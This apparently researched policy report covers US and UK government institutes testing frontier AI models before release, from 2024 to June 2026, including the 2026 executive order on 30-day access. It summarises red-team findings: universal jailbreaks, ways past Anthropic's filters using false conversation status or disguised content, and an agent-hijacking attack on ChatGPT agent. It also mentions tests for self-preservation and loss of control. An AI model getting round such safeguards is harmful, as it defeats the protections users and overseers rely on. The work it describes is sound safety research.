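The scores in the two technical reports depended heavily on the testers' methods. US AISI gave the June Sonnet largely the same machine-learning exercises both times, but allowed more attempts and more turns for the second report, and the model's average score fell from 46% to 30%. On UK AISI's apprentice challenges, the upgraded Sonnet rose from 36% to 46%, only a little of which is explained by the institute counting 13 challenges at that level instead of 14. Both models were already public by the second report. These changes are as large as most of the gaps between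 models in the two tables, so the scores would have been a poor basis for deciding to stop a launch.

### How long the institutes had

The exact length of each access window is not public. In both technical reports, the institutes refer to "a limited period of access" and give no start date.

US AISI announced its agreements 54 days before Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet and 98 days before OpenAI released o1. If it received nothing before the announcement, those figures are rough upper limits on its testing windows. OpenAI also gave its outside red-teamers various snapshots of o1 from October to early December. If the institutes' access began no earlier, they had about nine weeks at most, but OpenAI does not link the two. These limits don't help much, because a window as short as eight days would fit the evidence equally well. UK AISI had eight days with a later model, Claude Opus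 4.5, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

UK AISI cited "time constraints" as one reason it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities. With more time, its staff would have done more manual probing and tried harder to bring out the model's abilities. They had probed Sonnet by hand during its cyber test, but the report on o1 includes no results from manual probing.

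Staff time probably limited the testers more than computing time did. They had to read transcripts, find faults in the set-up and decide whether a failure was real, and the faults in o1 added to that work. In the Sonnet test, most attempts at US AISI's machine-learning exercises finished within four hours, and the testers could presumably run many at once.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
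| Access began | Not public | Not public |
| Public release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Joint report | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Days from release to report | 28 | 13 |

The companies had the initial findings before launch, but everyone else had to wait for the reports. The wait for the second report was less than half as long as for the first, probably because the institutes could reuse many of their tests and much of the first report's text.

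OpenAI's system card for o1, published on launch day, mentioned the institutes' evaluations in one sentence, which said they were "not included in this report". The card did include findings from the outside evaluators METR and Apollo Research, so OpenAI had no general objection to publishing outsiders' results. The most likely explanation is that the institutes had not finished their report, though they may also have preferred to publish it themselves.

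The sentence begins by mentioning OpenAI's "continued effort to partner with external experts". Anthropic had used the same words about the same institutes when it announced the upgraded Sonnet six weeks earlier, which suggests the wording came from the institutes, or at least that OpenAI borrowed it. At launch, both companies told customers that the government had tested the model, but not what it had found.

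### Whether either launch depended on the tests

The institutes begin both technical reports by warning readers not to take the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested a few kinds of ability, on a version that might differ from the public one, with methods that were still changing. In the Sonnet report, they add that judging the size of a risk requires information they had not examined.

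The disclaimer fairly describes the limits of the tests. Failing most of a set of hacking challenges doesn't rule out dangers that nobody tested for, and a model that passes them may still be safe enough if the developer monitors its use. The disclaimer also protects the institutes from companies that might advertise a government test as approval. But the institutes had set no public pass mark, so no result could count as a failure, and a company that received bad results had to decide for itself whether they justified delaying the launch.

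Under its own policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the company's evaluations and rated o1 medium, so OpenAI could deploy it. OpenAI does not mention the institutes' findings as part of that decision.

There is no public evidence that either launch date depended on the joint tests, and the available evidence weakly suggests that neither did. Neither institute reports that it asked for a delay or that a company offered one. UK AISI had less time with o1 than it wanted, but OpenAI still launched the model. Both institutes got past the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards, and Anthropic launched it with no reported fixes. The capability results also gave the companies little reason to wait, since neither model was far ahead of models already available to the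 public.

Both companies may still have built time for the tests into their original launch plans, but those plans are not public.

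## Testing as releases sped up, 2025

In autumn 2024 the two institutes jointly tested one new model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Between April and September 2025 the same two companies released six major models or products: OpenAI's o3, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Both institutes also changed their names that year. Reports appeared that OpenAI was giving testers much less time.

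### What the new names changed

The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the American one replaced "Safety" with "Standards and Innovation" in June. The change in stated aims is clearest on the American side. In August 2024 NIST wrote that the institute's evaluations would "help advance the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI". Thirteen months later, NIST (2025) dropped "safe" and "trustworthy" and described the work of both institutes as "promoting secure AI innovation", partly through better measurement and standards.

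The tests changed much less. Before the American renaming, US AISI tested o3's cyber and biological abilities, according to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2025). For GPT-5, released two months after the renaming, CAISI tested both areas again and added chemistry and the model's safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). UK AISI also kept some of its older interests. In September it tested Sonnet 4.5 for signs of misalignment, such as attempts at self-preservation, which is more a safety question than a security one in the usual sense.

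Both institutes continued to rely on voluntary agreements and to work with each other. An update to the consultancy BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reports that CAISI signed new memoranda with the two companies in August 2025. This is best treated as unconfirmed, because neither company mentioned new memoranda when it published an account of its work with CAISI the next month.

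### Reports of shorter testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called the change "reckless". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats both details. People involved also complained of too few resources and said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with competitors.

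The two figures may not be comparable. The six months Clifford described to MPs in 2023 was OpenAI's whole testing period after it finished GPT-4, while the "days" are what individual testers said they had. Even if the comparison exaggerates the change, a few days is very little time for the kind of work the institutes did in 2024.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two further complaints from the newspaper's sources. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune versions of its models to see whether someone could use them for dangerous purposes such as making biological weapons, but it had done so only with older, less capable models. It also tested checkpoints that it later changed. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff, quoted by Outsource Accelerator, called it "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated".

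OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. It added that there was no agreed standard for work such as fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, the head of its safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". Automation can speed up tests that a computer can run and score, but it helps less when an outside expert is trying to find a new way around a safeguard.

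None of these accounts names either institute among the testers who had only days. In the best-documented case from that month, METR tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini for 15 days. METR called this "a relatively short time" and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to a TechCrunch article summarised in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. TechCrunch first took this to mean that METR had less time than it had for o1, but later clarified that METR had not meant to suggest this, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*. METR's experience therefore shows that testers were short of time in 2025, but not that they had less time than in 2024.

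In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI named both institutes among the outside evaluators of o3 and reported that the longest continuous access any evaluator received before release was "more than 2 weeks". The next option on the form was more than three weeks, so if OpenAI answered accurately, neither institute had o3 for longer than that at a stretch, and either could have had it for far less. OpenAI gave an answer in the same range for GPT-5. Nobody has published when the institutes' 2024 tests began, so it is impossible to tell whether their testing time shrank.

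### When Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google told the same organisation that at least one outside evaluator of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a longer window, of between three and five weeks. But the evaluators had used the 6 May preview version, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been publicly available since 25 March. Google could call this access "pre-deployment" only because it did not count the March release as a deployment.

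Google had labelled that release "experimental". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that such releases let the company collect feedback from a limited group before the production launch, when it would publish its safety results. She said Google had already run safety tests. But as TIME pointed out, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier.

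Google took five months to explain the British institute's role. In April its spokesperson did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether either institute had evaluated the model. Google published a short model card (its equivalent of a system card) 22 days after release. On 28 April it added more detail and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, found that none of the technical reports Google published by the end of June named them either.

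On 29 August, PauseAI released an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in which 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that its models undergo safety checks "including by U.K. AISI" and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google then told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after 25 March, although its earlier reply could easily have been read to mean that the institute had tested the model before release.

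That establishes when the institute got the model, if Google's account is accurate. The parliamentarians had a stronger case that Google broke its promise on disclosure than its promise on testing. The Seoul text leaves the use of outside evaluations largely to the company, so Google could argue that its own tests were enough. But Google had also agreed to explain any role governments played in testing, and it did not do so for five months. PauseAI drew much the same distinction, concluding that Google had violated only the "spirit" of the testing commitment but had "explicitly violated" the one on disclosure.

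The parliamentarians were also right that calling a model experimental makes little difference to the risk once anyone can use it. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, and to disclose which government agencies were involved in each test and the exact testing dates. Those dates would have let people calculate how long each agency had access to the model.

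In early 2024 Google DeepMind had reportedly been the only company to give the British institute early access. A year later the institute received the company's best model too late to affect the model's first public release. The British government had little leverage. Kyle had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation.

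### Who tested the main models of 2025

| Model and release | Institute and subject | Version tested | Length of access | Results before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April | US AISI: cyber, biology. UK AISI: cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards | Early checkpoints and launch candidate; early safeguards | At most 3 weeks at a stretch | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4, May | US AISI and UK AISI: safeguards | Several early versions of the safeguards | Not stated | Probably some |
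| ChatGPT agent, July | UK AISI: safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI: security of the product | UK AISI: prototypes. CAISI: early access, then the released product | UK AISI: from May. CAISI: not stated | UK AISI: probably some. CAISI: main finding came later |
| GPT-5, August | CAISI and UK AISI: cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards | Early checkpoints and launch candidate; prototype safeguards | At most 3 weeks at a stretch; UK AISI's safeguard work began in May | At least some of UK AISI's |
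| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September | UK AISI: misalignment | Early snapshot | Possibly one week | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November | Google's safety report names no outside testers | "Similar earlier version" | Not stated | Yes, from unnamed testers |

OpenAI gave outside testers of both o3 and GPT-5 early checkpoints as well as the versions it was preparing to launch. This improved on the o1 test, in which the institutes struggled with a faulty early checkpoint, and it partly addresses the complaint about testing the wrong version. But OpenAI does not state how many days before launch the final candidates were ready, so an institute could have had two weeks with a checkpoint and only one day with the candidate.

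OpenAI's o3 system card lists the subjects the institutes tested but none of their findings, although it summarises the results of METR and the other outside evaluators. The institutes may still have reported in time, since OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators need its approval to publish pre-release results and that it has the final say over what goes into a system card. UK AISI was not eager to publish either. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December, acknowledged that the institute had so far shared its results mainly within government and with the companies.

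The GPT-5 tests also finished after OpenAI's staff had begun using the model widely, according to the Future of Life Institute. The public launch date matters less for risks that arise inside the company, such as a model acting against its operators' wishes. Testers looking for those risks would need access before internal use begins, a harder deadline to meet.

The evidence about timing is better for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic thanks outside testers in the system card for sharing their results "often with a very rapid turnaround", and includes a section on UK AISI's work. The Future of Life Institute gives 22 September as a date for UK AISI's access to an early snapshot. Its wording is unclear, but if access began that day, UK AISI had one week before the release on 29 September. In that time, UK AISI varied details of the test scenarios to see which affected the model's behaviour.

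Anthropic's own policy did not require it to delay the launch of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a longer test. As with the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the company judged that the model did not meet the threshold for a comprehensive assessment. It ran automated tests anyway and applied the stricter protections it already used for Opus 4.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how outside test results can inform a launch decision. Unnamed outside testers examined an earlier version of the model, and those who looked at radiological and nuclear risks rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second of four grades. Google compared the testers' findings with its own and used them in judging that the model had not reached any of its "critical capability levels", the thresholds at which it expects a heightened risk of severe harm. It then checked that the final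 version was not materially more capable than the one tested and ran limited extra tests on it.

Outside testers could therefore inform Google's decision, though Google still made it. The testers are not named, so it is unclear whether UK AISI was one of them. Google DeepMind's William Isaac and Owen Larter name three private firms among the outside experts who tested its models, including Gemini 3. They add that the company has worked with UK AISI since 2023 to test its "most capable models".

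### Weaknesses found and repaired

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of weaknesses that the institutes had found in their safeguards and products. These are the most detailed public descriptions of government testers changing a frontier product, but both companies had an interest in presenting the work as a success. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received "in-depth" access, including details of the safeguards and tools that are not public, but does not add its own list of findings.

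OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May. The institute received prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and the internal reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. OpenAI could also turn off individual protections so that the testers could study the others separately. The testers mainly looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single attack methods that work on a wide range of harmful requests.

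UK AISI attacked a prototype in repeated rounds, with OpenAI strengthening it between attacks, and the two met about once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or by retraining the filters. It corrected settings that had let harmful material pass in or out of the product without triggering moderation.

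By the end of testing, according to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards "substantially strengthened". Testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finding one, but OpenAI had disabled account bans for the testers.

This collaboration ran through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI does not date the individual repairs, so each may have come before, between or after the two launches. It also does not mention moving either launch, which is roughly what one would expect because it deliberately did not tie the work to a particular release. Each launch could go ahead with whatever improvements were ready, while the testers moved on to the next prototype.

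The sequence is clearer for CAISI, which received ChatGPT agent early and later attacked the released version. The product can browse websites and use a computer on a person's behalf, and early access helped the centre's staff understand how it worked. CAISI found two security flaws that, under some conditions, could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and then impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in.

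At first CAISI thought that other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. Its staff later combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent itself, and the full attack worked about half the time. They used ChatGPT agent to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them.

CAISI attacked the product after its release, so the repair could not affect the launch date. Even if CAISI had found the flaws earlier, the repair would hardly have affected the date, because it took a day at most, and finding the flaws took longer. A test that ended when CAISI first judged the flaws harmless would have missed the attack. That is a reason to give testers more time, though OpenAI's account does not give the number of days the second stage took.

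Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) concerns its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block attempts to get harmful help from a model. Both institutes tested several versions of the filters before the release of models including Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic gave them models with protections ranging from none to the full set and showed them the filters' scores for each exchange. Outside attackers see only whether the model answers, so the scores let the institutes learn much faster which changes to an attack helped.

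The testers found several ways past the filters. Some gave the filters false information about the status of a conversation, and others disguised harmful material so that the filters did not detect it. Anthropic fixed the weaknesses behind the first kind and improved its detection of the second. One universal jailbreak exposed a more basic problem, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that single attack. UK AISI and CAISI also built a system that improves attacks automatically. Anthropic was still using one of that system's results to strengthen the filters when it published its account.

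The redesign is the repair most likely to have delayed a launch, because it must have taken longer than correcting a single fault. But Anthropic says the discoveries came "both before and after deployment" without dating each one. If the institutes found the problem after Opus 4 came out, the redesign couldn't have delayed that launch. If they found it earlier, Anthropic either finished the redesign in time, postponed the launch without announcing it, or released the model with a weakness it knew about. Anthropic reports no change to any launch date.

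| Repair | Before launch? | Did the launch date move? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | Some probably before GPT-5; individual dates not public | No change reported |
| Flaws in ChatGPT agent | No | No: the product was already out |
| Anthropic's filters | Some before and some after | No change reported |

All three repairs were to systems that the companies run on their own computers and can update at any time. Launching first and repairing later is much easier for these systems than for a model that anyone can download, because a developer can't recall the copies. OpenAI argued that continuing work of this kind can achieve more than a single test before release, and the evidence on safeguards supports this. But with continuing work, there is no set point at which the developer has to wait for results, and the public can't tell from either account how weak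 the safeguards still were on launch day.

### The British memoranda

The British government also signed memoranda of understanding with developers in 2025. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, announced Google DeepMind's memorandum with the institute on 11 December. The memorandum extends a partnership based on testing to joint research, including research on ways to monitor a model's reasoning and on AI's social, emotional and economic effects. Google DeepMind agreed to share "proprietary models, data and ideas" to speed up this research, and the two plan to publish some findings jointly.

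Better research access could shorten later tests, since staff who already know how a company's models work have less to learn about a new one. But Isaac and Larter do not mention a minimum access window or a commitment to supply each new model before release. They also do not mention an agreed definition of "release", which would have been useful after the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

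## New US agreements and the 30-day executive order, January to early June 2026

Google DeepMind did not mention a minimum access window when it announced its memorandum with UK AISI in December 2025. Six months later, President Trump signed an executive order that specified up to 30 days of early access. His administration had previously opposed most government oversight of AI models, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did much to change that position.

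### Who in government had Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, for cyber defence, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The partners could look for such flaws and repair them before attackers had a comparable model.

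In the model's system card, Anthropic says it gave the model to outside testers, "including government organizations". The testers examined its cyber abilities, its usefulness for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, its capacity for harmful manipulation, and the risk of people losing control of it. Anthropic took their results into account in its overall risk assessment. It does not name the testers or say when they had access to the model.

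According to the card, Anthropic first let its staff use an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review. If no outsider had the model before then, government testers had at most 42 days with it before the announcement.

UK AISI had early access to Mythos, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, which gives no date. It is less clear whether any American agency tested the model before its release to partners. An Anthropic official told Nextgov that the company had briefed senior US officials on the model's offensive and defensive uses before any external release, and that its discussions had included CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that a co-founder also confirmed that the company had briefed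 the Trump administration. But a briefing only tells officials what the developer has found, and they need access to the model itself to check those findings.

The limited release seems to have been Anthropic's own decision. Anthropic says its testing showed the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems without human help, and that it chose a small group of partners "based on these findings". Its safety policy did not require the restriction. The government testers' results may have influenced the decision, since Anthropic used them in its risk assessment, but Anthropic does not give them as a reason.

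### What UK AISI measured

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports results on capture-the-flag challenges and simulated attacks on whole networks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025. In late 2024, the best models still failed more than half of the apprentice-level challenges, which are two grades easier.

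Capture-the-flag challenges test separate skills, but a real attack may involve dozens of steps across many computers. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

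A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview did not complete it. The model got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so the result is weak evidence of whether it could attack the industrial part.

The institute's simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. They had no active defenders or defensive tools, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. The testers also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. They concluded that the model could at least take over small, poorly defended company systems once it had network access, but they could not say how it would perform against well-defended ones.

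The institute also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. A developer or attacker who used more tokens could probably get better results from the same model.

In May the institute tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts in each test, the rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" could easily be chance. The first completion of "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of improvement. It came about a month after launch, in a model with the same name, so a single test before release would have missed it.

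The institute also shortened its estimate of how long AI cyber capabilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though the institute could not tell whether this was a lasting acceleration or a single jump.

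### The change of mind in Washington

Mythos Preview appeared while its developer, Anthropic, was in a dispute with the US government. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its tools for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the White House ordered federal agencies to phase out its products, as Nextgov recounts. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI four days after he started. Observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer.

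Agencies interested in the new model were therefore under orders to stop using its maker's products. By 16 April the White House was preparing to give them access to Mythos Preview anyway, according to the website Claw Times, which cited Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report. A few weeks later, officials were drafting guidance to help agencies get around the supply-chain designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

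Britain was also interested in the model for its own defences. Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026) describes preparations to let leading banks try it in secure, isolated settings. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote an open letter to business leaders about the model.

By early May the Trump administration was considering much more formal oversight. One plan would have required the Pentagon to safety-test AI models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The New York Times reported another plan, an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release. As Axios summarised it, some officials wanted the government to see new models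 first without being able to block them. The executive order Trump signed in June is close to this approach.

Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) attributes the reversal mainly to concern about Mythos. David Sacks, the White House's AI "czar" and a champion of deregulation, had also left in late March, before the model was announced. Tech Brew's *Trump's AI reversal* reports that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, took over his role and that people saw both as more concerned with security. The model probably changed some minds, but the people in charge by then were also readier to act on it.

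### The agreements of 5 May

On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI now had agreements with five of the main American developers.

The agreements cover testing before public release, further testing afterwards, and joint research. Developers often supply versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes.

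The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where testers could presumably use information about weapons or weaknesses in government systems that is too secret for ordinary tests. But less of this work can be made public, and the developer may learn less about why its model did well or badly.

Mythos Preview was not yet available to the public, so it may have been among the unreleased models in CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations, but NIST does not name the models. The total also does not show how many days CAISI had with any model or whether any developer waited for CAISI's results.

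NIST's announcement sets no minimum access window and no deadline for handing over a model. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters that the companies "would hand over new AI models" before public deployment. NIST says only that the agreements "enable" such testing. The announcement does not commit any company to submit every model or to delay one.

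Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. On 11 May the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's general site. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to Rozen. A source quoted in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) said CAISI staff had been given no explanation either. Officials would not say on the record whether the programme was continuing.

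The most likely explanation is a dispute over who should control testing. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself over who gets to regulate AI* describes a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials sympathetic to the industry. Removing a web page doesn't cancel an agreement, and two people familiar with CAISI's work later told Transformer that its testing had continued.

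### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. He called off the ceremony hours beforehand and signed a revised version in private on 2 June.

Several news outlets reported that the May draft had allowed the government 90 days of early access. This is well supported. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes the draft's wording, "for a period of up to 90 days", and *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the lobbying firm BGR, gives the same figure. Like the 30 days in the final order, the 90 days were a maximum, and both periods ended at the same point.

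| | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Consultation with the Commerce Department | Director of NIST | Commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Power to create mandatory licensing | None | None |

The cancellation followed an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", according to Lennett. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that he also told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

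None of these remarks explains why the administration settled on 30 days. BGR reports that some people in the industry had wanted 14, so 30 looks like a compromise. A shorter maximum also partly addresses Trump's worry about losing time to China. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, considered the cut a "minor win" for the industry and the rest of the order substantially unchanged. He thought Sacks had succeeded in delaying the order but had lost the larger dispute.

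### What the order provides

The section on frontier models in the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up both a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for working with developers.

The classified process is meant to establish how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides this after consulting other officials. Agencies can share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without seeing all the tests behind the decision.

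Only cyber ability counts towards the threshold. A model that could give substantial help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development was likely to be covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access, under rules to protect the developer's secrets, and then work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would receive the model early. The order gives the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure as a reason for early access. It separately asks CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate.

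In most of their earlier work, UK AISI and CAISI wanted early access so they could find out what a model could do and report back to its developer. The order also provides for a period in which defenders can use the model to repair their own systems. Project Glasswing was already doing this. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the roughly 50 original partners, who had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. An extra month before public release could help defenders even if the testers finished on the first day.

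Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) calculated in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that the 60-day deadline for the framework fell on 1 August. A White House official later told Semafor that the administration had met it (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*).

### What the 30 days cover

The order lets developers give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The period therefore ends when those partners receive the model, and public release may come much later.

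Many reports missed this. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) described a review 30 days before "a full public release". Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported that the government would receive models up to 30 days before developers released them "more broadly", which most readers would take to mean a full public release.

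Anthropic announced the release of Mythos Preview to partners on 7 April and released a public version, with extra safeguards, in the second week of June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. If the order had already applied, a full 30-day window before the April announcement would have opened on 8 March and closed about two months before the public release. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, so the government could have had its 30 days without delaying the April announcement if it had been willing to start with an early checkpoint.

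The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still be within the order's terms. The order does not require the developer to wait for the government's results or to act on them.

The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have the model before everyone else, so a public launch could be delayed by more than 30 days. A developer that gives the government access first and then releases the model to partners could easily take two or three months to reach the public. One that shares the model while still finishing it, and keeps the partner stage short, might lose no time. If a developer plans to release directly to the public, the order doesn't specify when the government's access should begin or end.

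The order also disclaims any power to stop a launch, stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats this assurance. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before sale, but Lennett found that both the May draft and the signed order ruled out mandatory approval of that kind.

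The assurance is limited because the order leaves in place agencies' existing authority under other laws, including the Commerce Department's export controls. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that thought officials were demanding more than 30 days could refuse to cooperate but could not sue on the basis of the order.

Critics disagreed about how voluntary the arrangement would be in practice. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" because it was voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order's "voluntarism" a fiction and feared that officials would use it to gain more control over AI. The law firm Taft wrote in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that taking part may become an industry norm.

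Thierer's worry is better supported than Sanders's complaint suggests. A company that sells to the government, or needs its goodwill on export rules, has good reason to accept a voluntary request. Later in June, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, although the order did not require OpenAI to agree.

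### CAISI stops publishing

The order did not explicitly give CAISI a role. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, while CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is only consulted through the commerce secretary. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June summarised by Gizmodo.

The same report said officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI was expected to continue testing models and sharing its findings with other agencies. A week earlier, OpenAI had called for strengthening the centre.

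There were some reasons to bring in other agencies. The NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than a standards agency does, and CAISI is small. It had about $15 million in funding for the year, while UK AISI had almost six times as much and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. But the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's "gutting of agencies" undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI risks.

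Secrecy is also easier to justify for details of how a model breaks into a particular system, which could help attackers, than for an overall score or the dates of a test, which usually would not. The pause did not directly affect any launch date, because CAISI could still report privately to developers, but it made it harder for outsiders to find out whether CAISI had tested a model in time.

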